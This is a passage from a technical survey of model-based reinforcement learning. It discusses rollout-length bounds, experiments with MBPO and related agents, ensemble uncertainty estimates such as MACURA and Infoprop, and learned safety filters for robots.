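Janner and colleagues extended their guarantee to branched rollouts. Theorem 4.2 compares the true return η[π] with η^branch[π], the return of a mixed process. In this process, the old, data-collecting policy acts in the environment up to some point, and the current policy then acts in the model for k steps:

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k+2}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_\pi + \frac{k}{1-\gamma}\,(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)\right].$$

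As in Theorem 4.1, ε_m is the model's error on the old policy's states, ε_π is the policy drift and r_max is the largest reward. The terms that contain γ^k shrink as the rollout gets longer, because more of the steps leading up to each state then come from the current policy. They combine into a single expression:

$$\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

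Raising the length from k to k + 1 lowers this expression by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last term of the bound by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). Since γ^k is never more than 1, the increase is at least twice the reduction. The bound is therefore tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge. This holds even if the model makes no errors on the old policy's states.

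The trouble comes from the 2ε_π in the last term, which is a worst-case estimate of how quickly the model's accuracy deteriorates as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues tested this by training a model on one policy's data, then continuing to train the policy and measuring the model's loss under each later version. The loss rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly for models trained on more data.

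They therefore replaced the worst case with ε_m′, the model's error under the current policy. This gives Theorem 4.3:

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_{m'}\right].$$

An agent can approximate the new quantity by extrapolating from the old one:

$$\varepsilon_{m'} \approx \varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_\pi\,\frac{d\varepsilon_{m'}}{d\varepsilon_\pi}.$$

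If the model's error is 0.02 on the old policy's states, the drift is 0.1 and the measured slope is 0.3, the error under the current policy is about 0.05. Theorem 4.2 in effect uses a slope of 2, which would give 0.22.

### When is one more step worth it?

In Theorem 4.3, an extra step still saves γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ), but now it costs only ε_m′/(1 − γ). The bound therefore improves with each added step as long as

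$$\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a drift of 0.1 and an error of 0.05, this holds while 0.99^k is above 0.5. The best length is then

$$k \approx \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69.$$

Here is how the answer changes with the model's error, for rewards between 0 and 1:

| Model error under the current policy | Best length | Hopping time | Gap the bound still allows |
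|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 1.84 s | 658 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 0.55 s | 1,690 |
| 0.09 | 11 | 0.09 s | 1,989 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | none | 2,000 |

Janner and colleagues used lengths of 1 to 15 in their Hopper experiments, far below 69. One reason not to take the rule literally is that the length that minimises a loose bound on the gap may not minimise the gap itself. Returns can't exceed 100 in this example, but the last column shows that even at the best length, the bound is many times larger than any possible gap.

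The best length is also very sensitive to quantities that the agent knows only roughly. Increasing the model error from 0.05 to 0.09 shortens the best rollout from 69 steps to 11. Janner and colleagues estimated the slope from the model's loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policies, whereas the theorem uses total variation distance for both the error and the drift. In a deterministic simulator, the model's total variation error is likely to be 1, and the drift cannot exceed 1, so the rule implies that the agent shouldn't use the model at all.

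Errors grow in size along a rollout, which is a major reason to keep rollouts short, but the bound also misses this growth because total variation ignores distance. In another respect the bound is too pessimistic, because the proof counts k steps of model error for every state, although a 15-step rollout also includes states that are only one or two steps from real data.

Comparing policy drift with model error is still useful. During training, the model becomes more accurate, which justifies longer rollouts, but the policy also nearly stops changing, which justifies shorter ones. It therefore isn't obvious whether rollout length should rise or fall.

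### The Hopper experiments

Janner and colleagues increased the rollout length during training on three tasks. On Hopper, they kept it at 1 for the first 20 epochs of 1,000 real steps each, then increased it linearly to 15 at epoch 100. On Ant and Humanoid, they increased it from 1 to 25. On the other tasks, they kept it at 1 throughout.

They compared the Hopper schedule with three fixed lengths:

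| Rollout length | Hopping time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, rising to 15 | up to 0.12 s | Best |
| 1 | 0.008 s | Kept much of the benefit |
| 200 | 1.6 s | Worse than the shorter lengths |
| 500 | 4 s | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

Janner and colleagues call one-step rollouts "surprisingly difficult to beat". Training on them also outperformed recent methods that ran longer rollouts from the initial states. They judged the model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on those rollouts gave worse results, so a rollout length is not necessarily worth using just because the model's predictions remain plausible.

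When the model was used for value expansion on top of soft actor-critic, expanding by a single step was also surprisingly competitive. Adding value expansion to MBPO brought no improvement in preliminary tests.

These comparisons all come from Gym's Hopper, and a rollout length that works well there may not help on other tasks. On *hopper-stand*, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 93 configurations of MBPO's settings with three runs each, and none brought a meaningful gain. The amount of simulated data may also confound the Hopper comparison. MBPO's standard setting is 400 rollouts per real step whatever their length, so longer rollouts supply more data.

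### What changes with a perfect model?

Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, varied rollout length while keeping the amount of simulated data nearly constant. They removed model error by using a copy of the Atari emulator as the model for six video games. Their main agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a model-free method that learns a Q-value for each of a small set of actions. For every real step, it took about 100 model steps, split into 100 rollouts of length 1, 33 of length 3, 10 of length 10, 2 of length 50 or 1 of length 100.

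Rollouts of length 1 gave the lowest scores in every game. In every game except Seaquest, they did little better than a control agent that made the same number of updates on real data alone. Longer rollouts clearly beat this control and approached the scores of an agent with 100 times as much real experience. Holland and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the deep network with a linear value function.

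The model was perfect, so model error can't be what limited the one-step rollouts. Holland and colleagues argue that a single step from a remembered state adds little to what the buffer already contains. A longer rollout produces unfamiliar experience that the agent would otherwise need real exploration to get.

On Hopper, however, one-step rollouts did far better than extra updates on real data. No experiment has established why the two results differ. One plausible reason is that an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the buffer may already contain the action the current policy would choose, taken in a similar state. Hopper's policy picks three continuous torques, so the buffer will almost never contain the same combination.

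Holland and colleagues then repeated the test with a learned model, pre-trained on the play of expert agents. In most games, the best rollout length was now in the middle of the range. In Asterix, for example, scores peaked at 10 rollouts of 10 steps. Space Invaders was an exception, because the model had trouble predicting the bullets, which are needed to score. When the agent learned its model during training instead, scores were generally lower, but the agent still consistently beat the control in three of the six games.

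Value expansion gains much less from a perfect model. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) gave soft actor-critic the simulator as its model on five control tasks, including Hopper, and expanded the critic's targets by up to 30 steps. Each extra step helped less than the one before, and in most cases going beyond about 5 steps brought no noticeable improvement. Perfect dynamics raised final performance by at most about 20% over plain soft actor-critic. On many tasks, learning curves with a learned model looked almost the same as those with the simulator.

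The researchers tested several explanations for this:

- *Noisier targets.* The spread of the targets did increase with length, by orders of magnitude. But a deterministic agent, whose targets don't become noisier, showed the same pattern. Averaging up to 30 simulated trajectories per target didn't help either.
- *Discounting.* Changing the discount factor made no difference, although they tested this only on the inverted pendulum.
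- *Unstable gradients.* The critic's gradients stayed within a reasonable range at every length, so they don't explain the lack of improvement.

The average target hardly changed with the length of the expansion. This suggests the critic already estimated the return well, so the extra predicted rewards corrected little. Retrace, a model-free method that takes the extra rewards from stored real trajectories and reweights them for the current policy, did about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster than a five-step expansion.

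Ding found a similar pattern in agents that learn from recorded data. Replacing the one-step model with a diffusion model avoided most of the compounding error, so returns stayed fairly high even with value expansion over 31 steps. But sequences of 32 steps were only marginally better than sequences of 8.

These findings on value expansion don't set a limit on rollout length for Dyna-style agents like MBPO. Palenicek and colleagues left Dyna-style training out of their study because a perfect model would give such an agent unlimited correct experience. Together with the Atari results, this suggests that model error is the main obstacle to long rollouts in Dyna-style training, while value expansion would stop benefiting after a few steps even with a perfect model.

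### Changing the length during training

There are reasonable arguments for both lengthening and shortening rollouts over the course of training. The model improves with more data, which favours longer rollouts later. But simulated data are most useful early on, when the agent has little real data and its critic is poor, which favours starting with longer rollouts and then shortening them.

Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein (2022), in *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL*, trained a second RL agent to choose the rollout length. Every 10,000 real steps, this agent could increase the length by half, cut it in half or leave it unchanged, up to a maximum of 32. Its inputs were the remaining budget of real steps, the current rollout length, the policy's average return, and how far the model overestimated or underestimated the return and duration of recent episodes.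 Its reward was the improvement in the policy's return.

They tested it on two classic tasks. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing up. Each score below is an average over 100 training runs, and scores closer to zero are better:

| Rollout length | Mountain car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | −188.9 | −151.3 |
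| 16 | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| 32 | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Falling from 32 to 0 | −166.7 | −148.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 32 | −168.0 | −144.6 |
| Rising to 32, then falling to 0 | −165.8 | −140.5 |
| Learned controller | −160.0 | −130.7 |

The controller scored best on both tasks. On mountain car, its rollouts on average grew longer and then shorter, while on acrobot it mostly chose short rollouts and eventually stopped using the model. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that schedules that end with short rollouts generally do better, but the results from the hand-made schedules are weak evidence for this. The standard errors are about 1.4 on mountain car and 4 on acrobot, so most of the differences could be due to chance, and on acrobot the schedule that shortened rollouts scored slightly worse than the one that lengthened them.

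The controller also takes a lot of computation to train. It learned from 2,000 complete training runs in a simplified simulator of each task, and Bhatia and colleagues then tested it on versions with altered gravity and other changes. Someone who has such a simulator may have less need for a learned model.

Lai and colleagues' controller for MBPO also sets the rollout length. Its inputs include the model's loss on held-out data and a measure of how much the policy has recently changed. These correspond to the two sides of the marginal rule, so the controller can respond to both without relying on the bound's constants.

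Some recent agents use a fixed rollout length instead of a schedule. *WIMLE* (2026) chooses a length of 1 to 8 steps for each task by experiment. The search starts at 1 or 2 on easy manipulation tasks and at 8 on hard ones, such as controlling a simulated dog or humanoid. On a hurdling task, performance remained stable at lengths of up to 40, but *WIMLE* still limits rollouts to 8 steps because longer ones slowed training and brought diminishing returns.

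All these methods use the same rollout length for every start state at a given time. But a model may predict 50 steps of flight well and fail on the second step of a landing, so other algorithms end each rollout separately when the model becomes uncertain.

### Running the model in both directions

In *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2020) generate longer trajectories without longer chains of predictions by predicting in both directions from a real state. A forward model predicts k₂ steps into the future, and a backward model predicts k₁ steps into the past. If the real state is the hopper at the top of a jump, the forward model could predict the landing and the backward model the push-off.

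The backward model, like the predecessor model of Aminmansour and colleagues, needs an action as well as a state, so the agent also learns a *backward policy* to supply plausible earlier actions. Lai and colleagues trained this policy on recent real data so that the simulated past would resemble the current policy's behavior.

No state in the resulting trajectory is more than max(k₁, k₂) predictions from a real state. In the bidirectional version of Theorem 4.3, this maximum replaces the total length in the error term. For a trajectory of 30 simulated steps, with 15 in each direction, the error term therefore counts only 15 steps of model error. In the earlier example, the best length becomes 69 steps in each direction, or 138 in total, assuming the two models are equally accurate.

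Measurements on a pendulum and on a version of Hopper without early termination support the idea. Two-way rollouts from the middle state of recorded trajectories had a much lower error than forward rollouts of the same total length from the first state.

The full agent also learned faster than MBPO on their six tasks, but it had other advantages. It used the model to look ahead when choosing real actions, and it started more rollouts from states the critic valued highly. On the modified Hopper, removing the lookahead hurt performance only slightly, while removing either the forward or the backward model hurt it much more. Without the backward model, the agent did worse than ordinary MBPO. Lai and colleagues suggest that it was learning how to act in good states but not how to reach them.

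Equal forward and backward lengths worked best on this task. On Ant, the backward model was much less accurate than the forward one, so the rollouts had unequal lengths in the two directions.

### Two lengths in one agent

A rollout can supply states that resemble those of the current policy, and it can improve the estimated value of a state. Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, argue that these purposes call for different lengths, so their agent runs two rollouts in sequence:

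1. A *distribution rollout* starts from a real state and runs for 20 steps under the current policy, as in MBPO. The agent stores the states it produces.
2. A *training rollout* starts from one of those stored states and runs for 5 steps. The agent uses it for value expansion, in training both the actor and the critic.

The agent trains its actor by differentiating through the training rollout, which must be short to keep the gradients stable. In Palenicek and colleagues' tests of actor training, the gradients on HalfCheetah exploded with rollouts of only 3 steps, even through a perfect simulator. The distribution rollout needs no gradient, so model error is the main limit on its length. The last prediction in a training rollout can be 25 steps from real data, the same distance as in MBPO's longest rollouts on Ant.

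On ten tasks from Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite, Kubo and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that lacked one of the two rollouts. The full agent learned fastest. The version without training rollouts works like MBPO, but it made only one update per real step, while MBPO usually makes 20 to 40. More updates improved this version but made it run longer, so MBPO can do better with more computation than it appears to in this comparison.

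The researchers also varied one length at a time, trying distribution rollouts of 0, 10, 20 and 40 steps and training rollouts of 1 to 9 steps. They concluded that the distribution rollout should be moderately long and five steps was a good compromise for the training rollout. In a separate test, they froze the model and the actor and trained critics from scratch. On three of the five tasks, critics that learned from the distribution rollouts were clearly more accurate, especially early in training.

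The biggest practical gain was in computing time. The agent took 3.7 hours for 500,000 real steps on Hopper, while the algorithm of Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, which adapts its rollout length to the model's uncertainty, took 73.3 hours. Across five Gymnasium tasks, the agent needed about a sixteenth of the time and learned at least as much from each real step. It was faster mostly because it made fewer updates.

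### Simulated endings for real trajectories

Branched rollouts suit off-policy agents, which can learn from transitions in any order. PPO, the on-policy method that many roboticists use for walking robots, needs unbroken sequences to estimate how much better each action turned out than expected. *Learning to Walk With Less* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the learned model only at the end of each sequence. It trained 4,096 four-legged robots in parallel in a physics simulator, which stands in for the real environment.

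Each robot normally takes 16 steps in the simulator between policy updates. In the new method, it takes 12, and a learned model generates the last 4. The next sequence starts from the last simulator state rather than the model's final prediction, so model errors don't carry over between sequences. The number of model steps rises from 0 to 4 over the first 100 of 500 updates.

The results for the Go1 robot, averaged over three training runs, show both the benefit and the need for care:

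| Simulator steps + model steps | Best reward |
|---|---|
| 12 + 0 | 13.0 |
| 16 + 0 | 33.3 |
| 14 + 2, from the start | 33.4 |
| 12 + 4, from the start | 9.2 |
| 12 + 4, introduced gradually | 33.4 |

With the gradual schedule, the agent reached a target reward after 19.64 million simulator steps, 29% fewer than the 27.53 million that ordinary PPO needed. Training time fell by only 12%, because updating the policy and the model also takes time. Without the schedule, using four model steps worked worse than using none, because the agent trained on a poor model from the beginning.

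The schedule mattered much less on the similar Go2 robot, where four model steps from the start gave about the same reward as ordinary PPO. On two ANYmal robots, which have a different build, even the gradual method fell slightly short of PPO with 16 simulator steps. Affonso and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having tuned the model only on the Go1. Their model also doesn't predict when an episode should end, so in a task with frequent falls it could continue a trajectory after the robot had hit the ground.

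## How can the agent tell where its model is reliable?

To end each rollout where the model stops being accurate, the agent needs an estimate of the model's error in each simulated state. It can't measure that error because it has no true outcome to compare with the prediction. Most methods estimate it from how much the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ, because when they differ, some of them must be wrong.

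### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

Suppose five networks predict the height of a hopping robot's torso after the next step, in millimetres. Each outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and for simplicity all five give the same standard deviation:

| Situation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hop on gravel | 1,199 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,201 | 7 |
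| Unfamiliar landing on a hard floor | 1,190 | 1,196 | 1,200 | 1,204 | 1,210 | 1 |

On gravel, the networks agree on the mean and all predict a wide spread, because the stones shift differently each time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so recording more hops would not reduce it. For the landing, each of the five networks predicts a narrow spread, but their means differ. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which recording more landings should reduce.

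The total variance of the ensemble's predictions is the sum of the two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here E is the number of networks and μ̄ is the average of their means. The sum is 49 + 0.4 = 49.4 on gravel and 1 + 46.4 = 47.4 in the landing, so the total standard deviations are almost identical, at 7.0 and 6.9 millimetres. An agent that looked only at the total spread couldn't tell that the simulation is good on gravel, where outcomes are random, but poor in the landing, where they are nearly deterministic.

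Gaussian processes brought uncertainty estimates into model-based reinforcement learning, most famously in PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011. A Gaussian process predicts a bell curve that is narrow near recorded data and wider away from them, so a single model can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. PILCO improved its policy by differentiating through these predictions. But Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets, as Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. In 2018, PETS replaced them with an ensemble of neural networks.

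### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the epistemic term above. For a state with several numbers, it becomes

$$u_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\|\mu_e-\bar\mu\|^2.$$

This measure does not account for the predicted noise. A disagreement of 5 millimetres counts the same whether the networks predict that the height will vary by 1 millimetre or by 50.

Other measures compare whole distributions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, who introduced this type of ensemble in 2017, added up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each network's prediction p̂ₑ and the average of all the predictions:

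$$u_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{e=1}^{E} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\hat p_e \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{E}\sum_{f=1}^{E}\hat p_f\Big)$$

An average of several bell curves is not itself a bell curve, so this quantity has no exact formula, and the agent would have to approximate it at every simulated step. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues therefore compare the networks in pairs, using the *geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

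$$u_{\text{GJS}} = \frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{f=1}^{e-1}\Big[\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal N_e\|\mathcal N_{ef})+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal N_f\|\mathcal N_{ef})\Big]$$

𝒩ₑ and 𝒩_f are the bell curves of two networks, and 𝒩ₑ_f is a third bell curve that lies between them. For a single quantity with the same standard deviation σ in both networks, the term in brackets reduces to (μₑ − μ_f)²/(8σ²). The average is about 0.0026 on gravel and 14.5 in the landing, which is a ratio of more than 5,000, while the variance of the means differs by a factor of only 116.

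Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues measure the model's reliability by the share of the total variance that comes from environment noise, averaged over the dimensions of the state. This share lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to choose a limit. It is 0.99 on gravel and 0.02 in the landing.

### Weighting, masking and stopping

The gentlest way to use such a measure is to give uncertain predictions less weight. This suits value expansion, where the agent can compute a target for each rollout length and average them. STEVE, one of MBPO's competitors in 2019, gives more weight to the lengths on which its ensemble agrees. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, use the weights

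$$w_h = \frac{\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:i}/\tau)},$$

where σ²₁:ₕ is the uncertainty summed over the first h steps and τ sets how strongly the weights respond to it. If τ is 0.1 and the sums after one, two and three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the three targets get weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. The third step was a bad one, so the target that includes it almost disappears.

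A Dyna-style agent can leave doubtful transitions out of the buffer. M2AC (masked model-based actor-critic, 2020) ranks simulated transitions by uncertainty and masks the most uncertain ones. Because the ranking is relative, the agent keeps some transitions even if the model is poor everywhere and discards some even if it is good everywhere. M2AC also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, an idea borrowed from learning on fixed datasets. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues object that in online learning the penalty can discourage the agent from going where it most needs data.

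Their own algorithm, MACURA, compares the uncertainty with a threshold and ends a rollout at the first transition that exceeds it. The threshold adjusts itself:

$$\kappa = \frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k$$

The agent runs many rollouts in parallel from states in the real buffer. After the first step of batch k, it records the 95th percentile of the disagreement, ûₖ, which measures how much disagreement is normal close to real data. The threshold is the average of these values over all K batches so far, multiplied by a factor ξ that the user sets for each task. In a Humanoid run, the threshold began comparatively high, when rough data were good enough to learn a first policy, and fell as training went on.

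The justification is a version of MBPO's guarantee that only counts errors inside the trusted region. For a rollout that stays there until step T, the return in the model can exceed the true return by at most

$$C = 2 r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next states in that region. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, T = 10 and Δ = 0.01, C is about 1.2, and the largest possible return over those steps is about 10.5. This is much more informative than MBPO's bound, but it covers only the return within the rollout. It also inherits the problem with deterministic systems, where Δ is likely to be 1 and C becomes about 123. Even with a small Δ, C grows with T, so MACURA never lets a rollout run beyond 10 steps.

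On the MuJoCo robots, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, especially Ant and Humanoid, and often finished above soft actor-critic, although M2AC and MACURA both later failed on other humanoid tasks. Part of MACURA's advantage comes from exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added *pink noise*, whose successive values are correlated, to its actions in the real environment, while MBPO and M2AC acted without noise. When Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues tried different kinds of noise on Humanoid, pink noise gave the best overall results for both MBPO and MACURA, and MACURA gained more from exploring than MBPO did.

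Their other tests on Humanoid suggest that details of the uncertainty estimate matter a great deal. Replacing the threshold with M2AC's ranking made performance substantially worse. Keeping the threshold but using M2AC's measure, which compares one network with the rest, made training diverge. Learning also became unstable with fixed values of κ and, more surprisingly, with a very strict threshold. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues suspect that the strict threshold left the agent with too narrow a range of data and that the critic overfitted to it.

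### Why a random network exaggerates randomness

MBPO, M2AC and MACURA all pick a network at random for each step of a rollout. In the landing example, one step may use the network that predicts 1,190 millimetres and another the network that predicts 1,210. Switching between them adds sudden changes in height of up to 20 millimetres that don't occur in a real landing. If the networks disagree this much at every step, the draws are independent, and the dynamics neither amplify nor shrink errors, the simulated heights will have a standard deviation of about 34 millimetres after 25 steps, compared with 5 in the environment.

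In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect on a random walk. The state is one number, and each step adds an action and a little noise. They trained five tiny networks on 1,000 walks of 100 steps, then used them to simulate 1,000 more. When they simulated walks by switching randomly between the networks, the walks soon spread much more widely than the real ones.

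Using one network for the whole rollout would avoid the jumps caused by switching networks, but the policy could then exploit that network's mistakes. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues propose Infoprop, which tries to remove the networks' disagreement from the simulated data while still keeping track of it.

### Infoprop, step by step

Infoprop treats the networks as noisy sensors that all measure the environment's true distribution of next states. At every step of a rollout, it does the following.

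1. *Fuse the predictions.* With Σₑ as the variance that network e predicts, the fused variance and mean are

$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\frac1E\sum_{e}\Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\Big(\frac1E\sum_{e}\Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e\Big).$$

Covariance intersection gives more weight to networks that predict less noise. It does not reduce the variance to a fifth, as combining five independent sensors would, because the networks share most of their data and their errors are correlated to an unknown degree. In the landing example, the result is a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 1.

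2. *Separate the model's noise from the environment's.* The fused variance is the estimate of environment noise. The spread of the means around μ̄ is the model noise:

$$\Sigma^{\Delta} = \frac1E\sum_{e}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^{\top}$$

3. *Draw a sample and correct it.* The agent samples a next state ŝ from a random network, as MBPO does. It then asks which environment state this noisy observation most likely corresponds to. The answer is a bell curve with mean and variance

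$$\tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s-\bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = (I-K)\,\bar\Sigma, \qquad K = \bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^{\Delta})^{-1},$$

and the agent draws the next state of the rollout from it. K is the *Kalman gain*, a standard tool for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. Suppose the sample is 1,210. On gravel K is 0.99, so the corrected mean is 1,209.9 and the agent keeps the sample almost unchanged. In the landing K is 0.02, which pulls the mean back to 1,200.2.

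Averaged over many samples, the corrected states have exactly the fused distribution, so the correction removes the variation caused by switching networks but keeps the environment's noise. For a single quantity, the variance of the corrected mean is K²(Σ̄ + Σ^Δ), which equals KΣ̄. Adding the remaining variance, (1 − K)Σ̄, gives Σ̄.

4. *Count the information lost.* If the networks agreed perfectly, the sample would determine the corresponding environment state. Disagreement makes it ambiguous, and Infoprop measures the ambiguity as the entropy of the corrected bell curve in bits. For one quantity with corrected variance σ̃² on a grid of width δ, this is

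$$H = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2) - \log_2\delta.$$

The information lost along a rollout is the sum of the entropies of its steps.

5. *Stop at a limit.* There are two limits for each dimension of the state, and the rollout ends as soon as any dimension exceeds either. After every refit, the agent computes the one-step entropy for all transitions in the real buffer. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of these values, which keeps the rollout in the trusted region. The limit for the running total is 100 times the 1st percentile, so a rollout may lose as much information as 100 exceptionally good predictions would. If the 1st percentile is 0.02 bits, the total may reach 2 bits, and a rollout that loses 0.1 bits per step can last for 20 steps.

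MACURA lacks the second limit. A rollout in which every prediction is slightly uncertain can pass MACURA's test at each step and still drift, so MACURA needs a fixed maximum rollout length.

Infoprop assumes that, within the trusted region, the networks do not underestimate the environment's noise and, more demandingly, that the fused mean is essentially right. The fused mean can be the half-gripping foot that random selection was meant to avoid, so the first limit has to exclude such states. But the entropy formula restricts how much the measured loss can grow with disagreement, because the corrected variance can never exceed the fused one. The loss responds to disagreement up to about the size of the predicted noise and barely responds to more. In the landing example, on a grid of 1 millimetre, the loss is 2.03 bits, and it would be no more than 2.05 if the networks disagreed ten times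 as much.

### How long the rollouts became

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues built Infoprop-Dyna, an agent that uses Infoprop but otherwise closely resembles MBPO. After 120,000 real steps on Hopper, they compared one of the 11 state values in simulated and real data. MBPO's schedule gave rollouts of 11 steps, and the values spread widely. MACURA's rollouts, of up to 10 steps, stayed closer to the real data. Infoprop's rollouts reached 100 steps and remained consistent with the real data. When all three methods could run for 100 steps, MACURA's predictions were accurate at first and then drifted.

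On four MuJoCo robots, with five training runs each, Infoprop-Dyna learned as well as or better than MACURA and clearly outperformed MBPO. Its average rollouts were much longer on every robot except Ant. It used the same settings for all four robots, whereas MACURA's ξ needs tuning for each task.

Better data did not always produce a better policy. On Humanoid, learning became unstable late in training even though the simulated data still matched the real data. On Hopper, lowering the one-step limit from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the cleanest data but unstable returns. Evidently, an agent can identify where its model is reliable and still fail for other reasons.

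### Racing a real robot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested Infoprop-Dyna on the Mini Wheelbot, the small unicycle robot that learned to race around a track. The robot turns partly by gyroscopic effects and partly through contact with the ground, and its wheel slips at speed. Small differences in torque quickly lead to very different motion, so the dynamics are difficult, and the task also needs long rollouts.

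The robot has only an estimate of its state from its sensors, so the model takes a short history of estimates and actions as input and predicts the next estimate. The program calculates the positions of the next 30 track points exactly from the predicted motion and the known layout, so the model doesn't have to learn the track.

A person first drove the robot around the track for one minute, using a joystick and an approximate model predictive controller. The agent then learned from its own driving. It completed its first lap after six minutes of real data and reached its best performance after 11:

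| | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive controller | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Learned policy | 0.5 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The policy took fast corners in a controlled slip, and the controller reoriented the robot using gyroscopic effects. This is impressive, especially since the agent set the motor torques directly.

The result is less conclusive as a comparison. Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run. Nobody had designed a controller for this racing task, so the policy was compared with a general driving controller under joystick control, which it beat. They also didn't train a second agent with ordinary MBPO rollouts, so the result shows that the whole system works on hardware but not how much Infoprop contributed.

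### Filters that keep the robot out of trouble

A *safety filter* protects a robot that learns on hardware by checking each action before the robot takes it and replacing any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The filter has to predict what each action will lead to, and a learned model is only useful for this if the filter can also detect where the model is wrong.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) trains a filter on Infoprop rollouts. Its agent, Dyna-SAuR, counts leaving the trusted region, where the model is certain, as a failure, just like falling over. The filter is itself a policy, and it outputs limits on the control policy's actions. For a cart that accepts forces between −1 and 1, the limit might be "at least 0.5 to the right". If the control policy then outputs −0.2, the cart applies 0.5. The filter receives a reward of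 1 for every simulated step that is safe and inside the trusted region, and a large penalty when the rollout becomes unsafe or leaves that region. It is also rewarded for restricting the control policy as little as possible. As real data accumulate, the trusted region grows and the filter becomes less strict.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that has to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track, and on a version of the two-legged Walker with limits on its height and tilt. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than two established safe-learning methods and Infoprop-Dyna without a filter. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run. However, Infoprop-Dyna earned more reward on both tasks.

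However, the count leaves out the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs to build its first trusted region. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, using 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker. The two safe-learning methods also trained for the same number of steps before the count began. Four million steps is more than ten times what MBPO needed to learn Ant. Eisele and colleagues point out that logged data from any other controller would also work, but this option requires such a log to be available.

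No uncertainty estimate can reveal a failure that happens just after a rollout ends, even if every step of the rollout is accurate. At 125 steps per second, ten reliable steps cover 0.08 seconds. Eisele and colleagues note that once their Walker has jumped too hard, nothing it does in the air can keep it below the height limit. A rollout that ends before the Walker reaches that limit contains no failure, although failure is already certain. Dyna-SAuR reduces this problem by looking ahead about 100 steps on average, but it provides safety only over a finite horizon.

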